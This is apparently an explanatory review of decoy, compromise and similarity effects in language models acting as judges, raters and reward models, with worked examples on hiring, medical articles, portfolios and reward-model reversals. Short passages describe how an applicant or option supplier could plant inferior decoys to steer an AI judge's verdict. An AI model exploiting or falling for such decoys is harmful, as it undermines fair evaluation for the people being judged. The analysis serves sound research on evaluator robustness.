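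Explicitly warning the models about the attraction effect did not significantly change either model's average bias across the six jobs. Valkanova and Yordanov's warning explained the effect, gave an example of a biased hiring decision and recommended ways to avoid one. For GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but slightly increased it for the other four jobs. With only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it does show that a warning can't be relied on. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

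Applicants could exploit these effects by submitting an inferior decoy CV under another name to make their real one look better. This would work best for an applicant nearly tied with a rival. Decoys can also arise by accident, for example when a database keeps an applicant's old CV beside the current one, or when a search system passes weak candidates to the model along with strong ones.

### Articles about medical treatments

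Real texts are harder to describe with two numbers. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked nine language models to rate the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments from 1 to 5. The three topics were monoclonal antibodies, hydroxychloroquine, and two types of blood-pressure drug. The model read three articles on each page of search results. One was correct, and another, the target, contained misinformation. The third was either a decoy with more obvious misinformation or, in the control condition, an unrelated article from the search results. Each model answered every prompt 45 times.

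Liu and He tested the models in two settings. In one, the prompt contained a single page of search results. In the other, it also contained the earlier pages from the same search session and the model's ratings of them. Two of the nine models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, are best left out of any count because their reported averages in the session setting are almost identical to those of a Llama model. The other seven models and three topics give 21 comparisons in each setting.

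| Setting | Decoy raised the target's rating | Decoy lowered it | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session in the prompt | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| One page at a time | 5 | 6 | 10 |

When the prompt included the session with its earlier ratings, GPT-4o rated the target misinformation higher on all three topics if a decoy was present. On blood-pressure drugs, the average rating rose from 3.02 to 3.51. Without the session, decoys lowered the target's rating about as often as they raised it, and with GPT-3.5 they lowered it on all three topics. Liu and He infer that memory of earlier judgments amplifies the decoy effect. The figures fit that view, but a model that sees its past ratings may also be adjusting how it uses the scale.

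This experiment provides weaker evidence than the hiring experiment. Liu and He replaced the decoy with another article and did not test a two-article menu, so the difference between the two conditions may come partly from the replacement. They also tested only whether the target's rating changed. If the correct article's rating rose by the same amount, the model's relative preference would be unchanged, and there would be no context effect in the sense used here. Finally, the 45 repetitions show how reliably a model responds to these articles, but not whether other decoys would have the same effect, since all the articles come from three topics.

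Liu and He also analysed the ratings of 540 people who did the same task. Across all search sessions, the decoy had no significant effect on any topic. It raised the target's rating in a few subgroups, such as people who had opened the decoy first when reading about blood-pressure drugs. But among people with no prior knowledge of hydroxychloroquine, the target's rating fell from 3.97 to 3.40. With so many subgroups, a few significant results in either direction are not surprising. Liu and He conclude that the models are more prone to decoy effects than people are. This conclusion holds for the session setting but is much less clear when a model sees one page at a time.

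### Models as stand-ins for people

Psychologists and marketing researchers also study these effects to see whether language models could replace human participants. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models and report that the models consistently showed similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. In repulsion, a decoy makes the target less popular. The maps of where each effect occurred differed somewhat from human ones. The results are qualitative and include no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the effects were large enough to matter in practice. Because the models showed both attraction and repulsion, a poor option placed near a good one can make the good one either more or less popular.

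*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models that imitated them. Each model, called a *digital twin*, had a prompt containing one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, preferences and background. The 1,784 people and their twins answered the same new questions across 19 studies, one of which tested context effects.

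| Effect | People | Their digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Present (coefficient 0.18, *p* = 0.01) | Not found (−0.24, *p* = 0.10) |
| Compromise | Not found | Reversed (−0.54, *p* < 0.001) |

A positive coefficient means that the added option helped the target. The people showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. The twins also moved away from the middle option, the opposite of what GPT-4 seemed to do with job candidates. The studies differ in their models, materials and instructions, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A twin is also meant to answer as a particular person would, which is a different task from judging which option is best. The twins were poor imitations in general, with an average correlation of only 0.20 between a twin's answers and its human's over all 164 outcomes. Even so, the result counts against any general claim that language models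 favour the middle option.

A third use of models as stand-ins is answering opinion surveys. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) gave PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Removing an answer the model hardly ever chose could change how often it chose the remaining answers relative to one another. In Johnson's example, one answer fell from 84% to 75% and another rose from 7% to 15%.

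The ratio between these two answers fell from 12 to 5, which violates IIA. Putting the unpopular answer back raises the leading one from 75% to 84%, which also violates regularity. The figures show that such shifts can happen, but not how common they are. They also aren't evidence of attraction, since one answer to a question about values isn't better or worse than another in the way a cheaper product is. An option can still matter even if the model almost never picks it, so a developer who drops unpopular answers to simplify a question may change the result.

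### Investment portfolios and the IIA index

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which covers twelve models that were publicly available in June 2026. The researchers asked each model to choose an annual investment portfolio based on its expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. One portfolio might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers excluded models that reason before they answer.

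Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter from the internal scores of the seven models with downloadable weights. They estimated it from repeated replies for the Claude and GPT models, and obtained it directly from Google's Gemini. They also presented each menu with the labels swapped and combined the two results to remove any preference for a letter or position.

The models chose sensibly by several standards. All twelve scored perfectly on *monotonicity*, meaning they gave a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than to one that was worse on both. Transitivity was also high, ranging from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four of the models.

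Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) was much weaker. To test it, Buchanan and Foster compared the odds of choosing A over B in a two-portfolio menu with the odds after adding a third portfolio, C. C always had a lower return and higher risk than both A and B, so it is not an attraction decoy, and the study gives no evidence about attraction.

The index depends on the factor *f* by which the odds change, in either direction, so that a doubling and a halving both count as 2:

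IIA score = 2 / (1 + *f*)

If the odds stay the same, *f* is 1 and so is the score. If they double, the score is 0.67, and if they triple, it is 0.5. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5. If adding C triples these odds, A's share of the choices between A and B rises to 82%. If adding C divides them by three, it falls to 33%. Both changes score 0.5, because the index measures how much the odds change, not which option gains.

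The last two columns of the table below help to interpret each model's IIA score. The second-to-last column gives Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how much an extra percentage point of expected return adds to a portfolio's log-odds. The last column divides the change in log-odds that corresponds to the IIA score by this estimate, which converts the score into percentage points of expected return. The conversion is rough because the score is an average over many menus.

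| Model | Transitivity | IIA score | Log-odds per point of return | Effect of C, in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
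| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

The scores run from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama model. For a single menu, these would correspond to a fifteenfold change in the odds and a 17% change. The table is not a reliability ranking, because a model that chose at random would have constant odds and score a perfect 1. The smaller Llama model is partway to choosing at random, since an extra point of return barely affects its choices. Gemma 4 responds almost 40 times as strongly to returns, so any disturbance changes its odds more. Measured in points of return, C has less effect on Gemma 4 than on the Llama model.

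A large change in odds may also change few choices. If a model picks A 99% of the time and adding C raises this to 99.9%, the odds grow tenfold and the score is 0.18, but fewer than one choice in a hundred changes. Buchanan and Foster similarly say that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the instability shows only when two options are nearly equal. This may be why Valkanova and Yordanov, who measured changes in probability, found that candidates worse than both others had little influence.

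Sampling error also lowers some of the scores. Buchanan and Foster estimated the Claude and GPT models' probabilities from about 50 replies per menu. With that many replies, a model that was exactly indifferent between A and B would average a score of about 0.9 even if C had no effect, and lopsided choices would lower the score further. Sampling error does not affect the seven models with downloadable weights, and their scores still cover the whole range, so sampling error alone does not explain the violations of IIA.

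Buchanan and Foster suggest the violations share a cause with position bias. They gave each model two identical portfolios and measured how evenly it chose between them. Gemma 4 always favoured one position and also had the lowest IIA score. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an equally strong position bias and one of the highest IIA scores. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.24.

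Training can reduce the effect of the third portfolio. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model to follow two specified attitudes to risk. One version's IIA score improved from 0.920 to 0.948, while the other's worsened to 0.800. But both versions became far more responsive to returns, so by the same rough conversion, the effect of C fell from about four points of return to 0.1 in one version and 0.6 in the other. Both versions learned an explicit formula for the value of a portfolio, but developers rarely have such a formula for the quality of an answer.

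### Written answers and models that reason first

The closest thing to a test of these effects in ordinary AI judging is a study of similarity. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, gave AI judges menus of three answers, two of which came from closely related models. The near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Across all prompts, this shifted the log-odds between the other two answers by 0.10, enough to turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. Within individual prompts the shift was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges. These results don't bear on attraction. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found a similarity effect and rejected an attraction effect, but in a model that classifies texts.

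Most of the evidence comes from choices that an AI judge of written answers never has to make. The choices between products, CVs and portfolios each depended on two explicit attributes, and people show the attraction effect most reliably under those conditions. If the same is true of language models, these experiments overstate how often a decoy would change a comparison between two essays. But a model might be better than people at recognizing that one long answer is a damaged version of another, in which case the effect could also occur with essays. Of the decoy studies described here, only Liu and He's used long texts (articles), and its results depended heavily on the setting.

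The models tested are also old. The newest model in Itzhak and colleagues' study was the first version of GPT-4, and Valkanova and Yordanov used a version from November 2023. The newest models in Liu and He's experiment, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, date from July 2024. Buchanan and Foster tested newer models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, but not for attraction or compromise effects. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

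A related gap is that almost all the models had to answer immediately. Valkanova and Yordanov asked for one letter, Buchanan and Foster recorded one letter, and Liu and He told the models to give ratings without an explanation. Many AI judges now write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and it is unclear whether this would weaken or strengthen context effects. Reasoning could help a judge identify that the third option has no bearing on the other two. But Simonson argues that people show context effects because they choose whatever they can most easily justify. Written reasoning could therefore strengthen the effects, since "B is better than D in every way" is an easy justification to write. Xie and colleagues found that GPT models remained sensitive to context when they produced suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which suggests that written analysis alone does not remove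 this sensitivity.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models acted as shopping agents that visited product pages and wrote down their reasoning before each step. Most of the experiments used pairs of products, but six models also chose from 20 sets of three. Having the highest customer rating of the three raised a product's chance of being chosen by 74 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Being listed first lowered it by 16 to 37 points, so reasoning had not removed order effects.

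Cherep and colleagues did not include decoys, so their experiment cannot show whether these models have an attraction effect. The model o3 picked the highest-rated product almost every time, so a decoy would have had as little chance to change its choice as it had with Flan-T5. This suggests testing for the effect in such models with leading products whose ratings are equal or nearly equal, since a decoy could change the choice only in those cases.

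## Similar and duplicate options

IIA requires a new option to take support from all the existing ones in the same proportion. That makes little sense when the new option duplicates an existing one, because people who didn't want the original have no reason to want its copy. So violating IIA can be sensible, and fixed choice ratios are the wrong standard for menus that contain duplicates.

### The red bus and the blue bus

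The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of the book that presented Luce's model. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two versions of the same Beethoven symphony with different conductors. Transport researchers later replaced the music with buses. In Bierlaire's version, from *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take equally long, and half of all commuters choose each. If some buses are red and the rest are blue, and each color counts as a separate option, all three options have the same score, so Luce's model gives each a third of commuters. The difference in color therefore lowers the predicted share of drivers from 50% to 33%.

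The error also occurs when a duplicate option is removed. Suppose half the commuters drive and a quarter take each colour of bus. If the company withdraws the red buses, their passengers should take the blue ones. But Betancourt (2026) shows in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that IIA keeps the ratio of drivers to blue bus passengers at two to one, so the predicted share of drivers rises to 67%. A reward model makes the same kind of prediction when it learns from choices among many answers and then compares two.

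Betancourt adds that it would be reasonable for the car to lose some commuters if the second bus shortened waiting times or provided more seats. Whether such a shift is reasonable depends on whether the options are duplicates in the ways people care about. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) defines two options as duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the choice probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged. By this definition, whether two options are duplicates depends on who is choosing. The two buses are not duplicates for a commuter who dislikes red, and two answers with the same content are not duplicates for a judge that also rewards style.

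### Many raters or one judge

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) apply Debreu's objection to language. Suppose a language model has to guess people's favourite pet, and half of them prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Given the guesses "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. Adding "feline" doesn't change anyone's favourite pet, but the logit model (another name for Luce's model) now gives each word a probability of one third.

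Xu and colleagues' alternative model has two equal groups of raters, who choose at random among the words that suit them. When "feline" is added to "dog" and "cat", dog lovers still choose "dog", so its share stays at half, while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The ratio of "dog" to "cat" choices therefore rises from 1 to 2. This violates IIA even though no rater's preference between dogs and cats has changed.

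A population can violate IIA even if every rater obeys it. In the invented figures below, all raters follow Luce's model and treat "feline" just like "cat".

| Raters | "Dog", against "cat" only | "Dog", with "feline" added | "Cat" | "Feline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog lovers (half) | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Cat lovers (half) | 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Everyone | 50% | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The ratio of "dog" to "cat" stays fixed within each group, at 9 in one and 1/9 in the other, but rises from 1 to 1.54 in the two groups combined. Gul and colleagues note more generally that a mixture of two Luce rules can behave very differently from any single Luce rule.

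If a single judge has to name the best answer and prefers reply A to reply B, adding a reworded copy of B gives it no reason to abandon A. If it prefers B, it may pick either version of B, but it shouldn't switch to A.

Developers should add up the probabilities a judge gives to duplicate options before picking the most likely answer. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that B is the right answer and 40% sure that A is. If a copy of B is added to the options, the judge can reasonably give A 40% and each version of B 30%. A developer who simply picks the option with the highest probability would then choose A, even though B and its copy together still have 60%.

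Counting people's votes carries the same risk. In an example from Gul and colleagues, people choose a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever colour the bus is. When three colours of bus are available, each gets 20% and the train gets 40%, so the train comes first even though most people still take a bus.

A prompted judge that runs many times can also resemble a population if it gives more weight to accuracy on some runs and to clarity on others. Similar answers would then split its votes as they split people's. A change in the ratio of votes for A and B therefore doesn't prove that the judge's comparison of them has changed on any single run.

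### How duplicates can reverse a reward model

The usual training formula for reward models assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so splitting votes between similar answers can distort the scores. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of raters prefer informative answers and 40% prefer concise ones, and every menu contains two informative answers and one concise answer. The first group divides its votes evenly, so each informative answer gets 30% and the concise one gets 40%.

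To match these shares under Luce's formula, the concise answer's score must be higher than an informative answer's by the logarithm of 0.4/0.3, or 0.29. A language model trained with this reward model will learn to write concise answers, which most raters like less. If the raters had seen one answer of each kind, the informative answer would have scored 0.41 higher, based on the 60–40 split.

The reversal follows a general rule. If both kinds of answer had equal scores, the formula would predict that raters choose each kind in proportion to its share of the menu. When raters choose a kind less often than that, fitting the formula pushes its score below the other's. The majority's favourite kind therefore loses if its support among raters is smaller than its average share of the menus that contain both kinds. Xu and colleagues give a formula for this share. If each menu has *n* answers, and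 each answer is of the majority's kind with probability *q*, then:

Support needed = (*q* − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*ⁿ − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The table shows the support needed when the language model already writes the majority's kind of answer 80% of the time.

| Answers per menu | Support needed among raters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

When menus are pairs, any menu that contains both kinds of answer has one of each, so the kind the majority prefers wins. With larger menus, the more often a model writes the preferred kind, the more support that kind needs to win. Xu and colleagues simulated 60% support for one kind of answer. Language models trained on pairs learned to produce that kind, while those trained on larger menus learned to produce the other. Xu and colleagues found the same failure in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferences without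 a separate reward model.

They also trained real reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers to the question of whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. To simulate raters, they had GPT-4 pick an answer, asking for a concise one 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. These simulated raters picked one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the options were one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

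The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. The one trained on menus of four predicted fewer than half, because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The reported experiment covers a single question, and its design makes a reversal more likely. GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers in the larger menus, slightly more than its 70% support. With 80% support, the same menus should not have reversed the scores. The result shows that the failure can occur in a real reward model, but not how often it occurs in ordinary preference data.

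Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from larger menus into pairs, though they warn that this may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the raters recorded. In the example with two informative answers and one concise answer, if each rater names only a favourite and the developer pairs it with each rejected answer, the concise answer wins 80 pairs and loses 60 for every 100 menus, so it still comes out 0.29 ahead.

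If the raters rank all three answers, those who prefer informative answers put both of them above the concise one. The informative answers then win 120 of their 200 comparisons with the concise one, which is the correct 60%. Full rankings like InstructGPT's therefore avoid this failure, but recording only which of four answers someone picked does not.

Near-copies can affect the result even when every pair of options has been compared. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the standard way of fitting a reward model is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for every option it beats. An answer can therefore score higher when a slightly worse copy of it is added, as reply B did under average win rates. The paper calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes the learned reward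 function. This is stricter than requiring that the winner stay the same, because all the scores have to stay nearly the same.

A different problem affects inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences. This method scores an answer by the model's probability of writing it, and it can fail even when raters see only pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. The method makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If both ideas have ten wordings, the model expresses the first idea 60% of the time. If the second idea has 100 wordings and the first still has ten, the first idea's share falls to 13%.

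Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers, since a long message can usually be worded in more ways than a short one. They offer proofs and simulations as evidence but did not test the prediction on real language models.

### Luce's rule and elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects*, a model of choice that handles duplicates better. Each option is a set of aspects, such as being cheap or comfortable, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains.

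The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* illustrate this with three cars. The Lexus and the Infiniti share aspects of quality and style with a total weight of 13. Aspects unique to the Lexus have a weight of 1, and those unique to the Infiniti have a weight of 2. The Focus has economic advantages with a weight of 12. Aspects that all three cars share can't eliminate any of them, so they don't count.

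| Menu | Lexus | Infiniti | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus and Focus | 54% | – | 46% |
| Infiniti and Focus | – | 56% | 44% |
| All three | 19% | 38% | 43% |

The Focus narrowly loses to each of the two luxury cars, but it comes first when all three are available. The luxury cars take support mainly from each other, so the Focus keeps nearly all of its own.

The difference between the two models is clearest for a perfect paraphrase. Suppose A and B share no relevant aspects and have weights *a* and *b*, and B′ is a paraphrase of B with the same aspects. Under Luce's rule, B′ adds another *b* to the total, so A's probability falls from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to *a*/(*a* + 2*b*). Under elimination by aspects, B′ adds no new aspect, so A's probability stays at *a*/(*a* + *b*). The first aspect selected leaves either A alone or both B and B′, which split the remaining probability equally.

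These predictions are easy to compare as changes in log-odds. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

| Comparison | Luce's rule | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|
| A against B alone | No change | Rises by 0.69 |
| A against B and B′ together | Falls by 0.69 | No change |

Neither model allows an attraction effect. Gul and colleagues note that both are random utility models, in which the chooser draws a ranking of all the options at random and picks the highest-ranked one available. Adding an option can never move another one up in a given ranking, so regularity always holds.

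### Testing a model that returns probabilities

Rajput and colleagues tested these predictions on Jev, a commercial model that classifies texts. A user sends Jev a text, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option without generating any text. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls to version 1.13.0 of the model.

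The researchers used 2,500 texts from three public collections: bank customers' queries, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the strongest wrong label in a preliminary run. The main analysis covers the 647 texts for which both A and B had a probability of at least 5%. They asked Jev to choose between A and B, then added a third label and measured how the log-odds between A and B changed.

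They report the changes in *nats*, the unit of log-odds based on natural logarithms. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. An even split becomes 55% to 45% after a shift of 0.20 nats, and 63% to 37% after a shift of 0.52.

#### Removing the noise

Jev's probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so even a third label with no influence would appear to change the odds. Taking the average size of the changes would not solve this, because random errors in either direction make the changes look larger. The researchers therefore ran every menu twice and used the differences between the repeats to estimate the noise:

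Corrected square = (observed shift)² − (*d*₂² + *d*₃²) / 2

Here *d*₂ is the difference between the two runs with two labels, and *d*₃ is the difference between the two runs with three. Suppose the true shift is 0.20 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The squared measured shift averages 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Each squared repeat difference averages 0.02, because it contains two errors, so the correction subtracts 0.02 and leaves 0.04, whose square root is the true 0.20. The researchers averaged the corrected squares over all the texts before taking the root, so the result measures the typical size of the shifts, whatever their direction.

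#### Similar labels and paraphrases

Every kind of added label shifted the odds by more than noise could explain. The table covers the banking and assistant texts, and its averages come from menus that listed the added label last. A positive average shift favours the correct label.

| Added label | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
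| Random, from the same collection | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Labels from unrelated subjects typically shifted the odds by at least 0.20 nats, although they received at most 0.1% of the probability. Similarity can't justify these shifts, since the added labels duplicated neither A nor B, but the labels rarely changed the final choice. Across all the banking texts, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 15% for a paraphrase and about 1% when the researchers repeated the same call.

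Adding a label similar to the wrong one reduced support for the wrong one, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have increased that support, so the results rule it out for these labels. But this was not a standard test of attraction, because the researchers chose the added labels for their similarity, not for being clearly worse than the wrong label. Labels similar to the correct one did not measurably reduce its support. Unrelated labels also slightly favoured the correct answer, so similarity may explain only part of the 0.10 shift.

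The result with the paraphrases fell between the two theories' predictions. The first row below shows Jev's average probabilities before the paraphrase, and the next two show what each theory predicts from them.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
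| Jev's result | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wording, instead of half. Jev seems to treat the paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original. The paraphrases may also have been imperfect, since a language model drafted them. The paraphrase scored higher than the original in a quarter of cases.

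For a single judge, the correct label keeping its probability matters more than the two wordings sharing theirs equally. By that standard, Jev handled duplicates well, even though paraphrases caused its largest violations of IIA.

#### Longer lists and separate questions

The shifts grew steadily as the researchers added labels. With labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 nats for a list of four, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of one nat could move a probability of 70% down to 46% or up to 86%. The longest lists also lowered accuracy across all the texts in this experiment from 85.3% to 81.4%. Labels from the same collection had a smaller effect, with a typical shift of 0.80 nats at 255 labels and a drop in accuracy of about 1.5 points.

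By contrast, adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. The dependence therefore comes from a question's list of options, not from the total amount of material in the call.

This suggested asking a separate yes/no question about each label as a remedy. The ratio between two labels' "yes" probabilities then stayed almost constant, with typical shifts below 0.02 nats for lists of up to 128 labels. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3% for separate questions and 84.9% for the list.

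One possible reason is that a text can fit two labels reasonably well, and a judge that sees both labels can compare how well each one fits. The experiment can't confirm this, because it changed both the form of the question and whether Jev saw the alternatives.

Scoring options separately doesn't always reduce accuracy either. The researchers also tested Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores each label on its own, on some of the texts where the top two labels were close. With two labels, Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev, at 74.7% against 72.9%. With 255 labels, most from unrelated subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.8% and Jev's to 62.7%.

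All these figures come from classification, where each text has one correct label, so they don't show how much accuracy a judge of written answers would lose. Rajput and colleagues' recommendation for Jev is to use the full list to pick an answer, and separate yes/no questions to get scores that are comparable across lists.

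## The argument that dependence on the choice set is an error

Duplicates can change how votes divide between two options, but they give a single judge no reason to reverse its ranking of them. A simple argument extends this to every added option:

1. How good an answer is depends only on the user's request and the answer.
2. An added option carries no information about the others.
3. A judge should rank answers by how good they are.
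4. So an added option should not change how the judge ranks the others.

In the router example, adding the muddled third reply doesn't change the text of A or B. Their quality is therefore the same as before (premise 1), and the third reply gives the judge no new information about them (premise 2). If the judge's task is to rank replies by quality, it has no reason to switch from A to B.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who defends the switch has to reject one of them. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes two ways a menu can matter. The menu can affect the criteria for a good option, which contradicts premise 1, or it can give information about the options, which contradicts premise 2.

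Economists usually state the conclusion as a rule about choices, which they call contraction consistency, Chernoff's condition or IIA. The rule, as *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) defines it, requires that an option someone would choose from a large menu remain a possible choice in any smaller menu that still contains it. The router judge breaks this rule because it picks B from three replies but not from two. Some theorists build premise 2 into the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mentions the view that the rule covers only menu changes that carry no information about how desirable the options are.

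Psychologists have often reasoned about people in the same way. According to Farmer et al. (2016), the attraction effect came to look like poor decision-making because it violates IIA and regularity. That inference also depends on the first two premises.

### Why developers want a fixed ranking

The most pressing reason to treat dependence on the choice set as an error is that it could let whoever supplies the options steer the verdict. Suppose a judge always picks one winner and obeys contraction consistency. If the judge picks A over B, it cannot pick B after someone adds C, because it would then have to pick B from the original pair too. The winner must be A or C. A supplier can therefore change the result only by adding an option that wins or by removing the current winner.

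A judge with an attraction effect gives the supplier of the replies much more power over the result. With the judge that added up ranks, for example, a supplier could break the tie between A and B in favor of either reply by adding a slightly worse version of that reply, without improving anything.

Sellers can use this dependence on the choice set to influence people. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* notes that decoys can influence buyers in markets from diamonds to pork. Decoys can also have benign uses, and the reference page *Decoy effect* lists one that nudged people towards cancer screening. With AI judges, the options could come from a shop that lists several products or a developer who enters several answers in a competition between models. Contraction consistency would not prevent all steering, since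 whoever supplies the options can still leave out the best one.

Developers also need to compare scores from different calls. Suppose a judge reads 80 answers in ten groups of eight and tends to give the best answer in each group a 9. The best answer in a weak group then ties with the best in a strong one, so a ranking of all 80 by score partly depends on which answers happened to be grouped together.

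The same problem makes a reward harder to interpret during training. As a language model improves, each answer is compared with better ones, so an answer that scored 8 at first might score 5 later. The average reward may then stay flat while the answers get better. Average win rates are an extreme case, because their average over the group never changes.

These are good reasons to want a judge whose assessments of an answer don't depend on the choice set, but they don't show that every assessment that does is wrong. A developer may even have to choose between comparable scores and accurate verdicts, as Rajput and colleagues found with Jev.

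### Whether money pumps apply

Philosophers often defend rules of consistent preference with *money pumps*. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), such an argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent that breaks the rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what offers it would face.

This argument is usually made against cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers the full professorship to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the candidate is back to the original contract and $60 poorer.

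A candidate who foresaw this would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore gives a version in which the payment comes first, which also works against people who plan ahead. With the same three posts, the dean offers to let the candidate pay $20 to end the talks and keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, a free swap to the assistant post.

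The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At the last offer, the candidate would swap the full professorship for the assistant post.
- Refusing the second offer therefore leads to the assistant post, so the candidate would accept the associate post instead.
- Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate post. The candidate would rather have the full professorship minus $20, and so pays.

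Refusing all three offers would have kept the same post for free.

The router judge's preferences between pairs contain no cycle, so a company that follows its verdicts can't lose money through a series of pairwise swaps that ends where it began. But a vendor who controls the menu can still exploit the company. Suppose the company uses reply A as its template and pays the vendor $20 for each change. The vendor offers A, B and the muddled copy, D, and the judge picks B. The vendor then withdraws D, and the judge picks A. The company has paid $40 to return to its original template.

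A company with foresight avoids this scheme too, because it would not switch if it expected to switch back. However, the vendor can instead ask for $20 up front to go away and leave A in place. If the company refuses, the vendor will let it choose freely among A, B and D. The company knows its judge would pick B from those three, so it is in effect choosing between A minus $20 and B. If the judge's preference for A over B is worth more than $20, the company pays, although it could have refused and kept A for free.

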